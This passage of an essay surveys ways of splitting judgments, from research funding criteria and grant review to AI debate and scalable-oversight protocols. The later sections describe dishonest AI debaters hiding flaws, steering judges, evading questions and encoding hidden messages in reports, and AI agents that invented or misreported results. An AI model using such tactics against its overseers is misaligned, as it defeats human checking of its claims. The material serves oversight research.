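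Kahneman lost much of his faith in decision analysis as a result. Lanir was troubled by how hard the experts had found it to judge the probability of one event given another, which a formula for combining the pieces would need. Allon told them the report had still been unusually helpful, because a few of its judgments and arguments had surprised him and made him think harder about the issues.

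## Research prioritization by separate criteria

Research funders make choices every year, while a foreign minister may face one like Allon's only once. Many funders already score their options on separate criteria. They first choose which problems to work on, then which projects to pay for.

### A product whose units cancel

The best-known split for choosing a problem has three criteria: scale, solvability (also called tractability) and neglectedness. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving created it. The career advice charity 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, turned it into a formula for the good that an extra dollar would do:

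good / extra dollar = (good / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources / extra dollar).

The three factors, in order, are scale, solvability and neglectedness. When they are multiplied, the middle terms cancel as in fractions, so the rule for combining them can't be wrong, which is true of few ways to split a holistic judgment.

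Suppose that a disease costs the world a million years of healthy life, and that funders spend $10 million a year on research into it. Experts expect that doubling the budget would solve 5% of the problem. Each percentage point of the problem is then worth 10,000 healthy years, a 1% larger budget solves 0.05% of the problem, and that 1% costs $100,000. The result is

10,000 × 0.05 × 1/100,000 = 0.005 healthy years per dollar,

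or $200 for each healthy year.

In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Halstead preferred to define solvability as the share of the problem solved per extra dollar. A reader replied that separate terms are often easier to judge. In technical AI safety research, for example, the reader would have trouble saying how much good another $1,000 would do, or what share of the problem another $100 would solve. The reader may be right, but the algebra can't show this because it is a claim about human judgment.

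The three factors differ a lot in how well people can check them. Scale can sometimes be checked by looking up statistics, such as the share of the world's ill health caused by cancer (about 8%) or malaria (2.7%). Annual spending is often public too. Solvability requires a prediction, and 80,000 Hours says it is typically the hardest factor to score. When a problem needs new techniques, they usually rely on judgment calls, ideally informed by a survey of experts. A checker can therefore sometimes settle the first two factors without an expert, but still needs one for solvability.

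### Redrawing the problem

All three factors also depend on what someone counts as part of the problem. Suppose the disease has a childhood form and an adult form.

| | Whole disease | Childhood form | Adult form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy years lost | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Research budget | $10 million | $1 million | $9 million |
| Share solved by doubling the budget | 5% | 20% | 1.25% |
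| Cost per healthy year | $200 | $25 | $900 |

The childhood form has a fifth of the scale of the whole disease, but it is ten times as neglected and four times as solvable, so an extra dollar spent on it does eight times as much good as a dollar spread over the whole disease. This helps someone choosing between the two forms, but it misleads someone comparing the childhood form with the whole of another disease, which may have an equally promising part. 80,000 Hours warns that well-chosen narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones, and that a motivated person could use this to make a problem look more or less pressing.

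A worse mistake happens when the three numbers refer to different problems. One checker might confirm that the disease causes the loss of a million healthy years, another that research on the childhood form gets $1 million, and a third that doubling this funding would solve 20% of the childhood form. All three numbers are correct, but combining them gives $5 per healthy year instead of $25. None of the checkers could find the mistake without knowing which problem the other two were assessing.

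It can be just as hard to decide which spending to count. For example, few institutes study the causes of ageing directly, but much other biomedical research contributes to the same goal. 80,000 Hours usually counts only the direct spending, then gives a lower solvability score to allow for the rest. So whoever scores solvability has to know how the spending was counted.

If importance, neglectedness and tractability are defined more loosely, a single observation can raise a cause's score on all three. *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* describes how a neglected cause scores well for neglectedness, then for importance because neglect has left the problem serious, and for tractability because nobody has tried the most promising approaches. Importance also means different things for different projects, according to the same post. It depends on the size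 of the total problem for someone inventing a new way to help the poor, but on how poor each recipient is for someone expanding an existing programme of cash transfers.

80,000 Hours score each factor on a scale where two extra points mean ten times as much, so the scores can be added instead of multiplied. They are reasonably confident that one problem is better than another if its total is at least four points higher (a hundredfold difference), and they treat a three-point lead (about thirtyfold) as a close call. These thresholds are not very cautious. If each score is typically off by one point and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the gap between two totals is typically off by √6, or about 2.4 points. Two equally good problems would then end up at least three points apart about 22% of the time, and at least four points apart about 10% of the time.

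### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

80,000 Hours weigh the totals alongside common sense and other evidence. They refer readers to *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), an essay published by the charity evaluator GiveWell and written by Holden Karnofsky, one of its co-founders. The essay contrasts two ways of making such decisions. A sequence thinker breaks the decision into key questions, makes a best guess on each, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. A cluster thinker considers the decision from several perspectives, reaches a conclusion from each, and gives more weight to the more robust conclusions, meaning those less likely to change with more information or thought.

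His example is a choice between charity A, which vaccinates children, and charity B, which does basic research to improve the odds of eventual space colonization. The sequence thinker estimates the lives each would save per dollar, then adjusts for uncertainty. She halves A's estimate twice, which leaves a quarter of it. She cuts B's by 95%, then by 75%, 80% and 95%, which leaves 1/8,000. B still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times A's, which it easily could be if colonizing space would make room for enough people. The cluster thinker counts the same calculation as one point for B, but she chooses A because it seems better run, experts favour it and charities like it have a better record.

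Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions, partly because one wrong estimate can ruin the result of sequence thinking. For example, the economist Robin Hanson argued for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) with ten propositions, each of which he considered 50% to 80% likely. If one of them should have had a probability of 1 in 100,000, his overall probability is at least 50,000 times too high. Karnofsky also notes that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models and don't let one extreme result dominate. He adds that someone who knows they are drunk should distrust any argument for jumping from a height, however large the promised benefits.

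But Karnofsky also thinks the world needs more sequence thinking. It makes assumptions explicit, so other people can criticize them, and it can lead to good ideas that go against conventional wisdom. GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates had probably helped more by raising new questions than by ranking charities. He therefore tries to investigate with sequence thinking and make the final choice with cluster thinking.

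Karnofsky supports cluster thinking with arguments and analogies rather than a comparison of past decisions, and he favours the method that is harder to supervise. A checker can confirm that experts prefer A, but how much weight that preference deserves is a private judgment. He admits that cluster thinkers often can't say exactly why they reached a conclusion. Experts also did worst at weighing evidence by judgment in the studies of hiring and diagnosis.

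An explicit calculation can include much of the same caution. Suppose that charities typically differ from the average by a factor of 10, and that speculative estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 100. If both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, an estimate that B is 10⁵ times as good as average should shrink to 10ˣ, where

x = 5 × 1²/(1² + 2²) = 1.

So the middle estimate is only ten times the average. A more solid estimate, typically wrong by a factor of about 3, would need to start at only 18 times the average to end up at ten times. Someone still has to judge how wrong speculative estimates usually are, but that question is narrow, and a funder that kept its old estimates could compare some of them with results.

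### What grant reviewers' scores show

Funders have far more data on choices between projects. From 2009 until early 2025, reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, scored most proposals from 1 to 9 on five criteria: significance, innovation, approach, investigator and environment. Each reviewer also scored the proposal's overall impact, and didn't have to derive that score from the other five. A panel then discussed the stronger proposals and voted on their overall impact.

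Reviewers often disagree. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 NIH proposals, and reported in 2018 that reviewers of the same proposal agreed no more than reviewers of different ones. All 25 had eventually won funding, though, so they may have been too similar in quality for agreement to show. Disagreement is less extreme when quality varies more. In 2014 and again in 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS sent some papers to two committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half the accepted papers would have failed a second review. The committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 37.5% of them.

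The criterion scores correlate with the overall score. Matthew Eblen and colleagues (2016) studied more than 120,000 applications for NIH's standard research grant and found that the score for approach best predicted the overall impact score, followed by the score for significance. This doesn't establish that reviewers built their overall view from the parts, because each reviewer gave both kinds of score, and an overall impression may have shaped the criterion scores.

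Elena Erosheva and colleagues (2020) looked for bias in how NIH reviewers combined criterion scores into an overall score. Black applicants received worse preliminary overall scores than white applicants, and differences in the criterion scores fully accounted for the gap. Replacing the overall judgment with a formula based on the criterion scores would therefore have kept the disparity.

Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, and found that better overall scores went with more publications, citations and patents, even after allowing for the applicant's past record. Ferric Fang and colleagues (2016) reanalysed grants from the same data that had scored in the top 20%, and found that the scores were poor at separating more productive projects from less productive ones. Both findings can be right, since reviewers may recognize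 a weak proposal without being able to rank the strong ones. When a funder can afford only the top tenth or so, its choices depend on how reviewers rank the strong proposals. Neither study tested whether a single criterion or a formula combining all five would have predicted results better. Neither had results for proposals that NIH rejected.

In January 2025 NIH reduced the five criteria to three factors. Reviewers now score the importance of the research, which combines significance and innovation, and its rigour and feasibility, which replaces approach. They no longer score the investigator and environment, but say whether the team has the expertise and resources the project needs and explain any gap. This replaces a vague comparison of reputations with a question much closer to yes or no. NIH wanted reviewers to concentrate on whether the research should be done and whether it could be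 done well. It also wanted to reduce their workload and the influence of an applicant's or university's reputation. Reviewers still judge the overall impact for themselves.

### Rating ideas before anyone tries them

The NIH studies cover only projects that reviewers liked. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, avoided that problem by having researchers carry out ideas assigned to them at random, whatever the ideas' ratings. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written 24. Other experts had rated the written ideas before the researchers began. The 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours on one idea and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, rated the results.

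| Average rating, out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas looked better on every criterion before people tried them, but lost that lead afterward. They ended up slightly behind, though with so few projects that difference could be due to chance.

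The ratings also did little to predict which individual ideas would do well. Among the AI ideas, the correlation between the ratings before and after was −0.02 for novelty, −0.32 for excitement, 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.09 overall. Among the human ideas, the correlations were −0.08, 0.21, 0.02 and 0.16, in the same order. With 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas, all of these figures are compatible with either no relation or a modest one. Asking separately about effectiveness did not clearly help, even though experiments test that criterion most directly.

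The reviewers' comments suggest one reason. Before the work is done, a reviewer might write that an idea would be exciting if the experiments showed a significant improvement. The reviewer is judging how good success would be, and someone still has to multiply that by the chance of success, as the safety team did with its two programmes. Adding a separate score for effectiveness, or averaging the two scores, does not replace that multiplication.

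Some criteria also interacted, since an impractical plan could make an idea more exciting. Reviewers were excited about one AI idea partly because it proposed having native speakers of several languages judge the results. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with an AI judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. Six AI ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, but Si and colleagues found that the AI ideas' ratings fell just as much when they excluded those six. Most of the fall probably came from weaknesses that showed only in the finished work, such as missing comparisons, high computing costs and methods that didn't perform well.

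Experts rated these ideas on sensible criteria, but their ratings predicted poorly what would happen. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, so other kinds of research might be easier or harder to predict.

### Correct steps in a rejected paper

Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents carry out whole research projects, from a question to a finished paper. They took the questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was whether the personality traits of language models can be measured and controlled through changes to the models' weights. The other was how to build an alarm for when a certain kind of model for tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and additional computing power for experiments.

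The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Researchers had to fix a bug in the software around the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft, but the agents did the research engineering themselves. An author of each original submission then reviewed the corresponding paper by the agents. The paper on traits received 2 out of 6 and the paper on the alarm 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

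The reviewers don't sort their objections by type, but most of the important ones are about what the agents chose to do or what they concluded from it.

| Paper | Objection | What was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | The five main traits looked hand-picked, and the results didn't extend to ten | Choice of cases |
| Traits | The agents trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting typical words | Choice of measure |
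| Traits | The training texts were small and homemade | Choice of data |
| Traits | The method was no better than an existing one in a fair comparison, so its purpose was unclear | Choice of goal |
| Alarm | The agents tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal would work | Inference from the results |
| Alarm | The recommended method was nearly the same as published ones | Relation to earlier work |
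| Alarm | The main text and an appendix described the method differently | A single step |
| Alarm | The agents rebuilt a rival method without comparing it to the public version | A single step |

The fifth objection shows the difference most clearly. The reviewer had worked on the same problem and agreed that the signals the agents tried don't work. A checker who tested those results one by one would have approved them all. But the agents concluded that no signal could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

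Checks caught some of the narrower errors. Five times, an agent doing part of the work invented or misreported a result. The agent in charge had been told to double-check, and it found all five errors before the final draft.

One objection is that the bad choices are also checkable, since "the conclusion goes beyond the experiments" can itself be a sub-claim. What the AI reviewers did in the experiment supports this. They rejected the agents' drafts in every round of self-review, and one wrote that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which is almost exactly the expert's complaint. They also noticed the hand-picked traits and the doubtful word counts. They caught these problems even though AI reviewers are known to be weak at judging what matters. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that they focus too much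 on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts do.

Finding the fatal flaws wasn't enough, because they appeared in a long list with many minor ones and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims even though they needed new data or a new approach. The agent on the alarm project had rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again, though it had about 110 hours left. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. It is also unclear how well the AI reviewers could judge quality, because they never saw a good paper and might have rejected one too.

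Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI agents had written them. The reviewers had spent months on their own answers, and one said that the agents' paper "misses the point of our paper". The core team says it doubts AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have influenced how it read the logs. A second attempt at the alarm with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, although it found suitable real-world data. Newer models may choose better. But the objections are specific enough for other experts to check, and most would still apply if the reviewers had been friendlier.

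### Which parts people can check separately

Separate checks have worked best for facts that stay the same whatever the funder decides, such as what a disease costs, how much money a field gets, whether a method has been published before and whether a result is real. Reviewers can often tell whether a team has the equipment it needs, too. These checks can rule out a bad project but rarely settle which of several good ones to choose.

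The evidence is much weaker for scoring a project's chance of success separately, and nobody has shown that doing so improves reviewers' predictions. The least successful step has been deciding how much each strength or flaw should count. In the safety team's choice between two programmes, that step means deciding how much more one goal is worth than the other.

Funders could test whether any criterion deserves more trust by scoring proposals as usual, funding some at random, including ones that scored badly, and comparing the scores with the results. They would need about 85 projects for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. At 100 hours each, as in Si and colleagues' study, that is 8,500 hours, or a little over four years of one researcher's time. Larger projects would take far longer, and someone would still have to judge whether each project had succeeded.

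## Arguments shaped to win approval

Grant applicants also write to win approval, but each submits only a few proposals a year and rarely learns which sentence persuaded the panel. An AI system in training may produce thousands of arguments and get a reward each time a judge accepts one. Over time, the system produces more of whatever judges accept, whether or not it is true.

Suppose 1,000 of a system's arguments contain an error, and a reviewer can recognize the error in 900 of them. Training then removes the kinds of error she penalizes. She can't recognize any of the 100 errors that remain, so she now catches none. The system makes far fewer errors than before, but her approval no longer helps anyone find the ones that are left. If a convincing false argument also takes less work to produce than a true one, training may add more errors of the kind she misses.

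A checker's past accuracy is a poor guide to how well she will judge arguments shaped to win approval. Someone who judges 98% of steps correctly when her colleagues make honest mistakes may do much worse with a system whose training has favoured the steps she misjudges.

Debate adds an opponent rewarded for exposing such errors. That helps only if true answers are easier to defend than false ones. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes measuring a debate format by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. Even in the paper's very simple model, debaters had incentives to confuse the judge or stall.

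### What a weak judge could decide

Irving and colleagues began the case for debate by proving that perfect debaters can lead a weak judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, such as finding the best move in a long board game. The judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, so its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million. The true number is 78,498, but the judge can't count that far. Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and she gives 41,538 primes below 500,000 and 36,962 above. These add up to her incorrect total, so at least one of them must be wrong. Bob picks the upper half, Alice splits that count in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over whether a single number is prime. The judge checks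 that number, so she does about 20 additions and one primality test instead of a million tests. For all numbers of up to 100 binary digits (about 10³⁰ numbers), the debate would take about 100 rounds.

The general result has the same form. Write H(q, s₁, …, sₙ) = 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question q after the statements s₁ to sₙ. Alice can win with perfect play exactly when

∃s₁ ∀s₂ ∃s₃ … H(q, s₁, …, sₙ) = 1.

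Alice has an opening statement that lets her answer whatever Bob replies, and keep answering until the judge rules for her. Each further statement extends the range of problems the judge can settle. Complexity theorists had already shown that every PSPACE problem can take this form. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a novice watching two experts play Go, who couldn't choose between their opening moves but can count the score at the end.

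The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob had to count the primes himself to know that Alice's figure for the upper half was wrong. If he could only guess which half was wrong, and Alice's error was always in just one of the two, he would reach the false number about once in a million debates.

Irving and colleagues didn't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters would at least have shortcuts for finding which part of a huge argument to attack, but after running debates with people, they called this hope overly optimistic. They concluded that if debaters can do only polynomial-time work, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions in the class MA. These conclusions have proofs that are short enough for a debater to write out in full and that a checker can verify quickly using random choices. Debate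 would then lose most of its theoretical advantage over having someone check the full argument.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano describe a problem they call obfuscated arguments, in which a debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so they know at least one step is wrong, but neither knows which.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be extremely hard to factor. The debaters disagree about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says it does, citing the result of a standard test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which could factor the number. The honest debater can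 therefore reply only that one of the two is wrong, and the dishonest debater can likewise reply that something in the proof of the test's reliability is wrong.

| | Sound argument | False argument with a hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The debater defending it | claims that a flaw is very unlikely | claims that a flaw is very unlikely |
| The opponent | claims that there is a flaw but can't locate it | claims that there is a flaw but can't locate it |
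| A step the judge picks at random | always correct | almost always correct |

Only the last row differs, and the judge learns little from it. Suppose she thinks a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to have exactly one flawed step. If she checks ten random steps and finds no mistake, her confidence that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 50.3%. She would have to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, if there is one.

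Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 would defeat a debate. The honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking the proof, so failing to find a mistake is evidence for the proof but not for the claims about X. They had more trouble with physics questions, such as one about icebergs and another about a ball on a string. Human debaters argued these before paid judges who had passed a reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could produce such an argument for every question they studied, and nobody could easily find the flaw without examining every step.

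Honest arguments on the same questions were also long, and many could fail because of a single mistake. The debates show that the problem isn't confined to number theory, but they don't establish how common it is, because the researchers hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

A reader asked why the two debaters couldn't each write out their whole argument at the start and let the other look for unsupported statements. Barnes replied that this works only for arguments short enough to write down.

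Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument in two cases: when it is small enough that random checks would find a single flaw, or when it is so robust that its conclusion can be false only if many of its steps are wrong. For example, if a false conclusion would require at least 100 wrong steps in a 1,000-step argument, checking 29 steps at random would have about a 95% chance of finding a wrong one when the conclusion is false. But they believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

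Holistic judgments often look robust because they rest on many pieces of evidence. The ten safety papers looked robust too, but they shared a theory, and a single mistake in it could undermine them all. A judge who checks papers at random and finds nothing wrong hasn't tested that theory.

### Repairs, and the return of the overall judgment

In the physics debates, dishonest debaters also evaded questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. Barnes and Christiano repaired these problems by introducing a fixed structure. In each round, a debater answers several subquestions, the opponent objects to some of the answers, and the debate continues on only one of them.

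Rewarding debaters for winning also encouraged overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening. One debater honestly says 98% and the other says 99.99%. If the judge favours whoever put more probability on what happened, the debater who exaggerated wins 98% of the time. A scoring rule that penalises confident errors heavily fixes this. If the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a debater gave to the actual outcome, the honest debater's average penalty is 0.098 and the other's is 0.184.

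The fixed structure created a new problem because a debater could give answers that were each true but misleading together, like the rearranged stories in the fact-checking studies. Suppose a debater defends the monitoring programme by saying that its pilot caught 90% of planted violations, that its staff are experienced and that it costs half as much as the alternative. All three claims are true, but they leave out that the monitor also raised an alarm on most harmless logs. The opponent may dispute only one claim and has no false one to choose.

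Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round: given all the answers in this round, which answer to the original question is better? The opponent can now dispute the implication and mention the false alarms. The debate may then move to how often the alarms occur and how much time they waste, which people can check.

But this further question restates the recombination claim, so the judge still has to weigh all the answers together. This is easier than the original task because she has only a few short answers to consider and an opponent has pointed to the likely problem. However often the debaters split the question again, she eventually has to decide how much the false alarms matter.

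### An opponent who states doubts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents a debate protocol, first published in 2025, in which the opponent no longer has to find the hidden flaw. One debater, the prover, supplies the sub-claims, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator states the probability that the right answer is yes.
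2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and lists sub-claims whose answers would settle the question.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A trusted random process draws an answer to each sub-claim from those probabilities, and a fixed rule works out what the answers imply for the question. If the estimator's earlier probability doesn't fit the new ones, the prover gains on average by having named the direction of the error, and loses if she named the wrong direction.
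5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 on it for higher stakes.
6. In the last round a person judges the remaining sub-claim, and the verdict replaces the random draw.

Suppose the prover defends a false conclusion with ten sub-claims. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, the opponent had to pick the false one and would succeed 10% of the time. Now the estimator can say that each sub-claim has a 90% chance of being true and that exactly one is false. The prover can choose a sub-claim and object that 90% is too low. She will usually be right, but she gains little because the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten smaller sub-claims in the next round, the estimate is off by only about one point.

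The protocol works well only if small errors about the sub-claims can't grow into large errors about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong. This bound must hold however the errors are correlated.

In the paper's example, 200 of 300 studies favour a drug, and about 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If someone picks the 50 at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, while the conclusion is certain to be wrong. The ratio of these probabilities, ρ, is therefore about 4. The safety team's rule, to fund programme A only if four sub-claims all hold, also has ρ = 4, since any one of the four could fail alone. By the same reasoning, a true conclusion that needs 300 separate steps has ρ =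 300.

For a debate with d levels of splitting, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things. If a prover can correctly answer every sub-claim and her splits are ρ-stable, she can expect a reward of at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does. And for any prover, there is an estimator with somewhat more computing power who holds her average reward to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

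where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. A prover who answers 70% of questions correctly can therefore get at most about 70% of what an honest prover can secure. The second result doesn't need stability, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by choosing unstable splits.

The main theorem in the 2025 version was wrong as stated because it defined stability using the probabilities of sub-claims conditional on one another. The corrected version uses each sub-claim's overall probability. Three of the current authors found and fixed the mistake. Descriptions of the result from 2025 rely on the incorrect theorem.

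### How much the new protocol settles

Brown-Cohen and colleagues think stability is a natural requirement for fuzzy questions, because people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise claims. They hope a program can check precise arguments, such as mathematical proofs, line by line. Debate would then be used only for questions like the one about the drug.

Some fuzzy questions can't be split this way. For example, a judgment about whether a government is preparing for war might depend on a single intercepted order whose meaning experts dispute. An honest prover who relies on the order has no stable way to split her argument, so the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss for the sake of safety, because the protocol can't separate true unstable arguments from false ones, but the loss may be large for strategic assessments.

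The saving in work also depends on ρ. With q sub-claims at each of d levels, the full argument has qᵈ leaves. Developers need roughly ρᵈ debates to get a useful training signal, so they save a lot when ρ is much smaller than q, but nothing when every sub-claim has to be true, because then ρ equals q. In the proof, the estimator's work can also grow as 8 to the power of q, which is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten. A trained model might estimate probabilities with much less work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

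Each sub-claim added to a round multiplies this limit on the work by eight, so the guarantee is practical only when each round has just a few sub-claims.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object to debate in general because it needs two equally capable systems, one of them truthful. The newer protocol partly answers this by rewarding the estimator for stating good probabilities instead of assuming it will. But the theorem proves only that a good enough estimator exists, and developers still have to find it by training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover. They also point out that their guarantee concerns average rewards, so a judge can't rely on it in any single debate.

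Bowkis and colleagues object that existing methods combine interdependent probabilities badly. Stability partly addresses this objection too, because it allows for errors that occur together. But the objection still applies to step 4, which needs a fixed rule for turning the sub-claims' answers into a conclusion. Two experts who disagree about how much a pilot test reveals about a year's work have no such rule to provide.

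### True reports that still steer the judge

A judge can also reach the right verdict in a debate and still be misled about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater correctly argues that it is, but chooses evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right answer about the bridge but may also form a view about who is to blame, a question nobody has debated.

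Even a correct answer can carry such a message. One of their examples amounts to searching for any one faulty part among many. Suppose three-quarters of the faulty parts are in one half of a machine, and an observer doesn't know which half. If a system names a faulty part at random, its answer is correct, but it also raises her confidence about which half has most of the faults from 50% to 75%. A system that can choose which faulty part to name can influence what she infers.

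Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for an earlier debate protocol, in which a debater reports the probability of each result in a long computation and an opponent may challenge any report. The debater can encode a hidden message by shifting every report up or down by a small amount Δ. If Δ is small enough, an honest opponent almost never challenges a report and the verdict hardly changes. Over T steps, the transcript's information about the message grows roughly in proportion to Δ²T until the message is clear. The shifts proven safe from challenge are below 1/2,400, so revealing one yes-or-no fact would take roughly six million steps. A debater using ordinary language chooses among whole pieces of evidence and could need far fewer steps.

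The partial repair lets the opponent challenge a run of reports whose errors lean in one direction, even if no single report is far off. Checking 100 reports together can reveal shifts about ten times smaller than checking one. Under the theorem, an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, and a debater who keeps making detectable shifts wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work, and smaller shifts can still go undetected.

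The theorem shows that the transcript contains the hidden message, not that the message changes what a person believes. But the concern applies directly to strategic advice. A minister who asks whether a neighbour broke a treaty will soon have to decide how to respond, and the examples she saw in the first debate may influence that decision.

### One system and one checker

Chen and colleagues removed the second debater. They treat a task as a computation that sometimes relies on a person's judgment, and want a checker to confirm the result using only a few of those judgments. No method can do this for every task, because when the result depends on every judgment being right, the checker has to confirm them all.

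Checking a random sample of the judgments can catch a false result if changing a small share of them wouldn't affect the result. For example, if changing up to 1% of the judgments can't affect the result, it can be false only if more than 1% of the reported judgments are wrong, and about 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding one of these. A separate proof has to show that the system carried out the rest of the computation correctly. This robustness is similar to stability and to what Barnes and Christiano required of an argument.

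Chen and colleagues expect many tasks to be robust, or to become robust if several people answer each question and the majority decides. But their opening example is a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. With 1,000 passages and three reviewers for each, changing two of the 3,000 verdicts can change the result. Asking more people reduces random mistakes, but the result still depends on every passage.

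A checker who controls the computer can reduce the work of checking by rewinding the system. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the checker saves the system's state, asks one question, restores the saved state and asks another. The system can't adjust its second answer to fit the first, because it has no record of the first. Barnes and Christiano's rules for debates between AI systems similarly let an opponent question a copy of a debater saved when it made a statement. Rewinding fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the checker doesn't reset.

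Guan and colleagues tested their checker on tasks with up to about 67 million judgments, which came from a small program that classifies handwritten digits. The checker needed a median of about 76 judgments. It ran faster than repeating the computation only for tasks with about seven million judgments or more, and took an eighth of the time on the largest. The method treats the judge's answers as correct by definition, but a person answering 76 questions might make mistakes.

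Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for a person who makes mistakes. Suppose a check would pass a false claim with probability at most q if someone carried it out correctly, and the person does so with probability at least c. The check as she performs it passes a false claim with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

She rejects the claim if any check fails. She accepts it once the product of these limits over all the checks so far falls to her chosen error rate, such as 5%. The limit holds no matter how the AI system adapts its answers.

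The main example is a conference organizer who checks a timetable for clashes. If the timetable must meet 100 requirements and a bad one may break only one of them, a random check can miss the problem 99% of the time. The organizer would need 299 perfect checks to bring the chance of passing a bad timetable within the 5% limit, although going through the whole list takes only 100. If she performs each check correctly 98% of the time, she needs 305, and a good timetable is guaranteed only a 0.2% chance of passing them all. If a bad timetable always broke at least ten requirements, 29 perfect checks would be enough.

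Splitting works better when each small check can expose a flaw anywhere in the whole. To check a claimed product of two large matrices (grids of numbers), a person can multiply both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. If the product is wrong, the results differ at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with direct multiplication of the matrices, for the same total effort. Their target is to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time.

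| Method | Limit on accepting a false product | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true product |
|---|---|---|
| Direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five checks meet both targets, but these figures depend on assumptions about how mentally demanding each method is. When Zhang and colleagues halve the assumed demand of direct multiplication, that method also meets both targets.

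The model covers only statements that are definitely true or false, and someone has to know in advance how likely each check is to expose a false one. Claims that a timetable or a matrix product is correct meet both conditions. Nobody knows of a random check with a guaranteed chance of exposing a mistake in the claim that one research goal is worth three times as much as another.

### Debates in front of weaker judges

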